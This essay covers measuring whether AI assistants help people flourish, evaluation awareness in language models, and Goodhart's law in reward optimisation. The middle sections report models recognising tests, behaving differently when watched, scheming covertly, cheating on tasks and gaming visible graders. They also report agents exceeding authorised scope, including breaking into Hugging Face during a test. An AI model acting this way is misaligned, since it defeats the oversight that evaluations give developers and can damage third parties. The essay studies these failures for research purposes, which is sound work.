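Suppose a retired teacher called Ruth talks to an assistant every evening for five years. She is cheerful and sleeps well, and she says the evenings are just as she wants them. She has also stopped going to her choir, where most of her friends were. Researchers could know all of this for certain and still disagree about whether the assistant has been good for her, and another five years of records would not settle the disagreement.

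They would first have to choose an account of well-being, then decide which parts of Ruth's life to measure, over what period, and how much each part matters. To judge the assistant's effect on people in general, they would also have to decide whose lives count and how to weigh gains to some people against losses to others. And they would need a rule for cases where the assistant has changed what a person values.

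### Accounts of well-being

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) sorts theories of well-being into four families. Hedonic theories equate well-being with pleasure, good moods and satisfaction with life, and by that measure Ruth is doing well. Desire theories equate it with getting what one wants, including what one would want if better informed. Ruth has what she wants, though she might have chosen differently if she had known at the start that she would lose the choir.

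According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These lists usually include close friendships, and Ruth has fewer of those. In perfectionist theories, flourishing is the development of human capacities such as courage, compassion and practical wisdom, so whether Ruth is flourishing would depend on how the conversations have affected her character.

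Each account calls for different evidence. A hedonist could ask Ruth about her mood at random moments, and an objective list theorist could count how often she sees friends. A perfectionist would need to know how she treats people, which she may not report accurately. Laukkonen and colleagues would draw on all four accounts, because virtues help people reach their goals, and reaching goals brings satisfaction. Combining them works when the four measures rise and fall together, but in Ruth's case they don't.

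### Preferences as a stand-in

Developers often rely on the desire account in practice, because they train models on people's choices between answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. A preference only ranks one option above another. It doesn't record the reasons and values, such as health or honesty, from which people construct it. Ruth may prefer talking to the assistant over going to choir because she dislikes the new conductor or because she can no longer manage the bus. In the second case, a good assistant would help her find a lift.

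Some options may also have no ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure life in a country without political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. Giving each option a single utility score would impose a trade-off the person has not made.

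Preferences also adapt to circumstances, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. People may stop wanting what they can't have. If Ruth's choir had closed and she had eventually stopped missing it, a count of satisfied desires would show no loss. By the same measure, an assistant could improve people's lives just by lowering their expectations.

Economists have proposed repairs, such as ignoring choices made under addiction or correcting for bias in preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that every such repair relies on a standard that doesn't come from the preferences themselves. The smoker's case needed a normative assumption for the same reason.

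Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily weigh quality against cost. For a general assistant, they propose a standard based on the assistant's role and negotiated by the people affected. An assessor could then ask whether the assistant had been honest with Ruth and had supported her friendships. This is easier to check than whether her life went well, but it doesn't establish that it did, just as a good doctor's patients can still get worse.

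### Values that the assistant changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them and values each exposure at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each one at +100. If doing nothing would have scored zero, three exposures score −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his new ones.

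| Values used to score all three exposures | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob's original values | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's values at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob's final values | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

A recommendation system that learns from clicks roughly follows the middle row, so it is rewarded for converting him. Scoring by his original values would prevent that, but it can also lock people into views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them when the developer learned his preferences.

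We can't tell from the numbers alone which row is right. If the three exposures were exercise sessions, which Bob hated until he got used to them, many people would prefer the last row. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when values change. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so restrictive that in many settings it permits only inaction. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count. Researchers studying flourishing should choose the row in advance and ask participants about their values before they start using the assistant, since nobody can collect that record later.

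### VanderWeele's flourishing measure

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, developed a twelve-question measure of flourishing. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) defines flourishing as how close someone comes to "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", and counts the person's surroundings as part of that life. Earlier questionnaires focused on psychological well-being, according to *Longitudinal associations between domains of flourishing*. *Vitality Revisited* reports that VanderWeele argued in 2017 that existing measures had left out health, financial stability and virtue.

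| Domain | What the two questions cover |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole; usual level of happiness |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether one's activities are worthwhile; whether one understands one's purpose |
| Character | Whether one always acts to promote good; whether one can give up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Contentment with friendships and relationships; whether they are as satisfying as one would want |
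| Financial stability | Worry about monthly expenses; worry about safety, food or housing |

People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 on the financial questions means they never worry. The Flourish Index is the average over the first five domains, and the Secure Flourish Index is the average over all six. *Higher exposure to childhood adversity associates with lower adult flourishing* describes the Flourish Index as flourishing at a given time and the Secure Flourish Index as flourishing over an extended period, on the grounds that people need some security to keep the other goods.

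Other domains are possible. VanderWeele's definition includes a person's community and environment, but the index leaves them out because people agree less about what makes a good community. Teubner's *AI and Flourishing Initiative* describes a project at VanderWeele's Harvard programme that uses six dimensions, including planetary, community and spiritual well-being.

The Global Flourishing Study put the twelve questions and many others to 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories, mostly in 2023. The researchers plan four more annual waves with the same people up to 2027, according to *Sociodemographic variations of belief in life after death across 22 Countries*. Repeated surveys can show how an individual's life changes, but five waves cover only about four years, a small part of a life.

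In the first wave, Indonesia had the highest average on the ten non-financial questions, at 8.47, followed by Mexico and the Philippines. Japan had the lowest, at 5.93. On all twelve questions, people who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, and people who never attended averaged 6.86. Married people averaged 7.34, and divorced people averaged 6.85. These figures compare different people at one time, so they don't show that attending services or being married makes anyone flourish.

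The choice of domains can reverse a comparison between countries. India scored higher than Sweden on the ten non-financial questions, 7.43 to 7.04. Adding the two financial questions put Sweden ahead, 7.10 to 6.87. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether financial security is part of well-being or only a cause of it, and publish both rankings.

### Do the answers measure flourishing?

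One check is whether a person's answers to the twelve questions tend to rise and fall together. Researchers usually report this as Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r* between them, and with answers on a common scale, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

For all twelve questions, alpha ranged from 0.77 in Kenya to 0.96 in Hong Kong. A long questionnaire can reach values this high even when its questions are weakly related. By this formula, Kenya's alpha corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.22 between questions, and Hong Kong's to about 0.67. Averaging the answers therefore hides much more in Kenya than in Hong Kong.

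Reliability also doesn't show that a survey measures flourishing, because the answers may be consistent only because cheerful people give high marks to everything. The evidence here is mixed on construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions that surveys often use to sum up a whole life. One asks how satisfied people are with life. The other, Cantril's ladder, asks them to place themselves on a ladder between their worst and best possible lives.

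In all 22 countries, life satisfaction had a higher average correlation with the other eleven flourishing questions than the Cantril ladder did. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the ladder, and Padgett and colleagues expect that switching to life satisfaction would change its rankings considerably. But even life satisfaction had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the other questions in Kenya, compared with 0.72 in Hong Kong. Across countries, its correlation with the character questions was 0.30. A developer who asked users only about life satisfaction would learn little about some of the other domains.

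This study compares people's answers with their other answers in the same survey. Reports from friends, medical records or observed behaviour would be a more independent check, which is most needed for the character questions. One of these is whether the person *always* acts to promote good in *all* circumstances, and a thoughtful person might well give a lower answer than a complacent one. An assistant that flattered its users, as the GPT-4o update did, could raise their scores without improving their character.

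Comparing cultures requires that people whose lives go equally well give similar answers. Indonesia's lead of about 2.5 points over Japan could reflect better lives or, in part, a greater readiness to use the top of the scale. The study of childhood adversity found alphas of 0.91 and 0.89 for a Chinese version of the two indices, which shows that answers were consistent but not that a 7 means the same in Chinese as in English. Comparing each person's answers with her own earlier ones avoids much of this problem unless her standards have changed, and an assistant might change them.

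### Weights and averages

Suppose Ruth scores 9 for happiness, 9 for health and 3 for relationships, while her neighbour scores 7 for each. Their arithmetic means are both 7. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which gives

$$\sqrt[3]{9\times 9\times 3}\approx 6.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt[3]{7\times 7\times 7}=7.$$

The geometric mean penalises imbalance. One more point for relationships would raise Ruth's mean by about 0.63, and one more for happiness by about 0.22. With the arithmetic mean, either would add a third of a point. Someone who thinks no amount of cheerfulness makes up for loneliness has a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

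Weights matter as much as the kind of average. If relationships count half as much as each of the other domains, Ruth's arithmetic mean is 7.8 and she is ahead of her neighbour. If they count twice as much, her mean is 6 and she is behind. Equal weights are also a choice, and asking more questions about one subject can have the same effect as giving it more weight.

Another difficulty with the geometric mean is that its ranking of people can depend on where the scale starts. Someone who scores 6.3 in all three domains is slightly ahead of Ruth on a scale from 0 to 10. If the scale ran from 1 to 11, every score would rise by one and Ruth would be ahead by 7.37 to 7.3, though neither life would have changed. Researchers do alter the scale. *Conceptualizing care partners' burden, stress, and support for reintegrating Veterans* describes a version of the flourishing measure that runs from 1 to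 7.

Combining scores across people requires similar choices. If an assistant raises the scores of 90 users by half a point each and lowers those of 10 users by four points each, the average rises by 0.05. A developer could truthfully report an improvement, while someone who gives priority to the worst off could reject the assistant based on the same figures. VanderWeele and colleagues report both the average level of flourishing in each country and its inequality, which tends to be highest where the average is lowest.

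These sums also leave out everyone who isn't a user. When an assistant writes someone's love letters, it also affects the person who receives them. Laukkonen and colleagues would consider marginalised groups, animals and perhaps eventually AI systems. Each added group broadens the claim and makes evidence for it harder to collect.

Researchers also have to choose how much weight to give future years. If each year counts 10% less than the one before, a good year two decades from now counts about an eighth as much as a good year today. If each year counts 1% less, it counts about four-fifths as much. An assistant that does a student's homework could score well at the 10% rate and badly at the 1% rate.

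Nobody can wait decades to measure flourishing before every release, so Laukkonen and colleagues suggest early signs that might predict it, such as a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. Another is whether people can later do alone what the assistant first helped them do. Such signs are called surrogate outcomes, and researchers would still have to follow some people long enough to find out whether they predict flourishing.

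### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

The best-known attempt to score AI models on flourishing comes from Gloo, a technology company that works with churches. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 1,229 questions. It used VanderWeele's six domains of flourishing and added a seventh, faith and spirituality. The paper acknowledges that VanderWeele regards religious community as a path to flourishing but not as one of its principal components.

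About 69% of the questions have fixed answers, and many of these come from exams in subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and moral judgement. The others ask for advice, for example "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Language models acting as experts grade the advice against 25 criteria. They also grade it on any other dimension they consider relevant, so financial advice that mentions talking to one's family can earn a score for relationships. The final score is a geometric mean across the seven dimensions.

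OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, and no model reached the threshold of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The average score for faith, the seventh dimension, was 35, and o3 got 43. Without that dimension, o3's overall score would have been about 78.

The grades for advice are hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, answered 23% of the health exam questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Yet its health advice scored 88, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered 70% of the exam questions correctly, scored 79. This suggests that the judges reward the manner of an answer more than its soundness, although good advice on mood swings may not require much knowledge of anatomy. Hilliard and colleagues had not yet compared the judges' grades with those of human experts.

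The grading criteria may explain part of this. An answer can earn up to 12 points for referring to the principles of a dimension and agreeing with most of them. It earns one point if it would plausibly increase the user's lasting well-being, which the judge has to guess. (The positive weights in the published list add up to 30.25, but the formula divides by 32.5, so even a perfect answer would get only 93.)

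The benchmark uses no data about users' lives. It could grade what an assistant told Ruth about her choir, but not whether she went back or was glad she did. Hilliard and colleagues say that someone would have to follow people over time to find out whether they flourish as a result of the advice.

Gloo has since built a separate version with Christian expert judges and criteria that emphasise biblical grounding. In June 2026, Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* reported that none of 36 models scored above 78 and that the average score for faith was 50. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the questions and the standard are different. Gloo attributes the low faith scores partly to the models' tendency to give secular or neutral replies, which many users would consider a strength.

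### From answers towards lives

MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* came out of a workshop of 80 experts in October 2025. They looked for effects on people in three areas: reasoning and agency, curiosity and learning, and emotional and social life. They listed 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity, and wrote scenarios with examples of appropriate and inappropriate behaviour.

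A follow-up project, ImpactBench, plans to test models in long conversations with simulated users and to check the model judges against human raters. That would fix two weaknesses of Gloo's benchmark, though simulated users can't show whether a real person's life improves. The scores on its site are still synthetic examples. One of its criteria for a good benchmark, that later models should score higher than earlier ones, is risky. A benchmark that detected the problem with the GPT-4o update would have scored the later version lower, and so would have failed this criterion.

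In a May 2026 paper, Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call for "positive alignment", meaning AI systems that stay safe and also actively support flourishing. They criticise existing benchmarks for relying on single questions and answers, and want studies that follow users over time to learn whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent. These studies would combine users' own reports with observations of them, and would track skills and resilience as well as mood. The paper is a research agenda and reports no such study of its own.

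### Whose view of the good?

Critics object that any fixed index imposes one view of the good on everyone it measures. A Confucian might ask whether Ruth has met her obligations to her family, which none of the twelve questions covers directly, and many Buddhists consider freedom from craving more important than satisfaction. The danger grows if developers train assistants to raise the index. Ruth's assistant might then press her to return to the choir to raise her relationships score, regardless of what she wants. Laukkonen and colleagues share this worry about paternalism and ask who has the standing to define flourishing.

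VanderWeele replies that people broadly agree on his domains. He chose the first five because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. According to *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, he claims only that all six are at least part of what people mean by flourishing. That is a good reason to measure them, but it doesn't determine their weights, as the comparison of India with Sweden shows.

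Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities set the goals. This avoids imposing a single standard, but an assistant may influence the goals its users choose, as with Bob. The developer's claim would then be that users got closer to their own goals, which might differ too much to measure on a common scale of flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues add that avoiding the subject is not neutral, since rules about which requests an assistant should refuse already contain judgements about what is good.

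A more modest approach is to publish the score for each domain and claim an overall improvement only when the result holds under any reasonable weights. If a user's mood, health and friendships have all improved and nothing else has got worse, nobody needs to agree on how much each one matters. Clear harms don't require agreed weights either. An assistant that encourages a depressed teenager to kill himself fails by every account of well-being that anyone is likely to defend, and a tester can check for that without defining the good life. Testers can therefore verify some things without a full definition, but they can't reach an overall verdict on Ruth, who is happier and has fewer friends. Until somebody defends a set of weights, the evidence supports only those two separate findings.

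## Do current models behave the same when they are not being tested?

A tester can check whether an assistant encourages a suicidal teenager, but the result holds for real teenagers only if the assistant answers them as it answered her. Santos-Grueiro's theorem left open whether any real system behaves differently when it detects a test. Studies since 2025 have found that several do, though some behave worse during tests.

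Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" loosely. It can mean that a model can recognise a test, that it mentions the test in its reasoning, or that it acts differently as a result. Only a change in behaviour makes a test result misleading, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

### Recognising a test

The usual way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues tested nine models this way in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts. The best score was an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

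Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tried 12 newer models on 746 transcripts for *EvalDetectBench*. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. But the answers depended a good deal on the question. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never called the task a test when asked what had motivated the task, but nearly always did when asked where the task came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can be built from real work. All the models also rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, which can distort a comparison.

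The real transcripts in that study came from public sources. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used OpenAI's own traffic and measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised tests, mentioned them, or reasoned about how it was being scored or overseen ("metagaming"). The middle column covers real conversations in which the model wrote a new final reply.

| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming |
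|---|---|---|---|
| Called the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Mentioned being tested in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoned about scoring or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The model mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations largely involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

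A system that recognised tests this accurately, and misbehaved whenever it judged a conversation to be real, would fail only about one in 10,000 of the scheming tests but misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. Santos-Grueiro's limit on the difference in behaviour is also too loose to be useful when recognition is this good. The figures are evidence that GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real conversations well enough to behave this way, but not that it does.

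Models seem to get better at detecting tests as they get larger. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this improvement followed a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe on internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

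### Saying so

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, worked with OpenAI on a study published in September 2025. The researchers could read the models' chains of thought, including those of an early and a late version of an experimental model from one large training run. Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between the two versions. In some examples, the model speculated about what the scoring might reward.

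That is a single run, but others show a similar rise. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from mentioning tests 20% of the time to 80% during training. They also cite *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which found that metagaming appeared in OpenAI's o3 purely from training for capabilities. So a model can develop this behaviour without being trained on safety tests. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

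A model can recognise many more tests than it mentions. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in about a quarter of the scheming tests, but identified nearly all of them as tests when asked. Outsiders see even fewer of these mentions, because companies often publish only summaries of a model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) found more evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning than in the summaries.

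### Acting differently

A model that mentions being tested might have behaved the same way if it hadn't noticed the test. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

Apollo and OpenAI tested a method for reducing scheming. OpenAI trained o3 to read and reason about rules against scheming before it acted, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the model may also have become better at recognising tests. Hobbhahn reports that covert behaviour increased when they removed the model's awareness of being evaluated and decreased when they injected it. Some of the improvement may therefore occur only during tests, though we can't tell how much from these results.

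Suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested had a similar effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model found that internal readouts linked a belief in being tested to a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly says whether the belief made those choices better or worse. I think the objection is right, because an audit makes a model look too safe if it behaves well because someone is watching, and too dangerous if it is careless because nothing seems real.

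Anyone with ordinary access can also tell a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some attempts added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one environment. *Value Leakage* used a similar note on a task that measures whether a model's own values bias its answers, and the note reduced the bias in almost all the models tested.

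Both notes tell the model that its *behaviour* is being examined, which is a strong hint to behave well. The results may therefore show how models act when they can guess the right answer, rather than how merely being in a test affects them.

### The same decision in tests and in real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) separated those two effects in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied what OpenAI's agents do when they get a warning mid-task by comparing a test called "Respect warnings" with similar decisions in de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

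Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in test attempts than in real ones, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points depending on the model. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

This is probably because many models guessed wrong about what the test was for. When they worked out that they should respect warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will think it should ignore the warning.

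Those figures are only correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Naming the correct objective raised success substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Hsu and Arnesen take this as a sign that awareness alone need not change behaviour. But the models already mentioned the test in most attempts, so they may have learned little from being told about it. A stronger experiment would start with models that believed the task was real.

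The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and all six models came from one company. Still, this is the most direct comparison available, and it goes against the assumption that models always behave better when tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. So although the test gave the wrong rates, a developer could still have used it to choose the safer of two models.

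### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid artificial tests by starting from real conversations. OpenAI's researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and again in real use after the model's release.

When a kind of misbehaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common than with the previous model, replay gave the correct direction of change in 84% of cases. In the categories where replay could be compared with a standard set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, replay was correct in 12 of 13 cases and the standard prompts in 7.

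Replay was less impressive at forecasting the rates themselves. Across three releases, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the outcomes on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast would correlate well because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times as common as others. A fairer comparison is with a forecast that the rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the model for which the researchers made forecasts before seeing the outcomes, replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. However, it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

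The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the replay system and the live one. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging because engineers can fix such differences, but the estimate was made after the fact.

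Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. A new model might run a command that the old one never tried, so there is no record of the result. OpenAI's researchers had another language model simulate the missing responses, using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. They then asked a third model to tell the real session from the simulated one. The simulated session passed as real 11.6% of the time with none of these aids and 49.5% with all of them, about what guessing would give. The 49.5% result shows only that a judge based on GPT-5.4 could not tell the sessions apart. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated responses can still give a replay away, and that newer models are better at noticing them.

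Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. An independent auditor could therefore get rough estimates for chatbots, but this has not been shown for agents.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be contained. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk also happened during cybersecurity tests. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

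These events count against the idea that models reliably hide bad behaviour from testers. The tests revealed serious misconduct, and the results for GPT-6.1 Astra were bad enough to stop its release. But because customers never used that model, nobody can now learn whether it would have overstepped as often with them.

The tests may also have helped cause the misconduct. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to OpenAI, the models in the Hugging Face incident became focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. An Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues, described in *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, supports this explanation. They trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. On alignment tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it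 behaved no worse than the ordinary model. But when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do, such as helping with a terrorist plot.

Tests could exaggerate how dangerous a model like that is in ordinary conversation. But a business might score its agents' work automatically, and such a model could treat that work as a graded task. Misconduct during a test can also do real damage, as it did to Hugging Face, whatever the agents thought they were doing.

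### What would count as success

The most convincing result would be a series of successful forecasts. Before each release, the developer would publish the rate it expects for each kind of misbehaviour, with a margin of error. After release, somebody else would measure the rates in real use. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than assuming that nothing has changed, over several releases and for agents as well as chatbots. The GPT-5.4 study used much of this design, but its forecasts did not meet that standard, and OpenAI measured the rates itself.

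The count after release would also need a check that doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read to identify misaligned actions. If that reasoning hid the model's intentions, the forecast and the count could agree and both be too low. For agents, a reviewer could compare a sample of the graders' verdicts with what happened to the files and accounts involved.

Forecasts that are accurate for one model could still fail for a later model that is better at spotting tests. Researchers could reduce that risk by persuading a model that a test is real use, or that a real-looking task is a test, and showing that it misbehaves about as often either way. Even then, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of one million, so it could first be recorded in real use.

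## Why a measured proxy parts from the value it stands for

A model that behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it may still earn misleading scores if its developer trained it to raise those scores. Training favours whatever raises a measure, including behaviour that does nothing for the value the measure stands for.

People usually state this as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own 1975 version was that statistical regularities tend to collapse when used for control. Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the social scientist Donald Campbell had already seen the problem independently.

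### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure and a goal diverge. They often occur together, but some are much more harmful than others.

Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the measure. A user's rating of an answer reflects its real value to her and also irrelevant things, such as her mood. Choosing the best-rated answers therefore selects for good moods as well as good answers. Let the rating *M* be the true value *G* plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed around zero. Then

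$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}\; m.$$

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an answer rated 4 has an expected value of 2, and the other 2 is luck. Anyone who knows the variances can correct for this by halving the scores, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that it is only unavoidable error and not what Goodhart's law is about. That seems right for choosing between answers, because a higher rating still means a higher expected value. But a developer who reports the winning ratings as the gain to users will overstate that gain.

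In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in unusual ones. Most worried users have little to worry about, so the reassuring replies in a developer's records are usually good. If training pushes a model to be more and more reassuring, it will also reassure a user with chest pain. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise because it doesn't appear in ordinary cases.

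Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. Users who get help tend to come back, so return visits are a fair sign of help. If the developer has the assistant end each conversation with a teaser for the next one, visits will rise but users will get no more help than before. This can happen even if the developer has misunderstood nothing, because the teasers break the link between return visits and help.

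Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. A product team whose bonus depends on ratings might show the rating buttons only after easy questions. An assistant trained to win ratings could similarly ask for one whenever a user has just said thank you. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

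### When errors can be very large

With normal noise, stronger selection always brings more real value, though less than the scores indicate. This depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A high score can come from high value, a large error or some of each. Under normal distributions, two fairly large deviations are more likely than a single enormous one, so high-scoring answers tend to have both high value and a large error in their favor. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are unusual but not vanishingly rare, an enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error and is almost no evidence of high value.

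The table compares the two cases. True value is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and both kinds of error have a variance of 3. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

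Up to a score of 4, the heavy-tailed measure is at least as good a guide as the other. Beyond that, picking answers with higher scores makes the outcome worse, and under strong enough selection the developer does no better than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the same pattern more generally. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

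Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalising KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model's distribution of answers from the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors in the reward are light-tailed, loosening this penalty allows arbitrarily high true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original.

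Suppose the original model gives a certain useless answer once in a billion times, and the measure overrates that answer by a million points. A model that gives it once in a thousand times gains about 1,000 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.013 nats, so a penalty on that divergence would hardly discourage the change.

Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of actual reward models, which score answers in training, and found results consistent with light tails. The warning about heavy-tailed errors therefore concerns other sources of reward, and they note that heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world.

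### Values left out of the objective

The measures in the examples so far are wrong about their subject, but a measure can also be accurate and incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that optimises only some of them.

They use the example of a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the example caps the sum of the four attributes' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designer tells the system to maximise revenue and engagement. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

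| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

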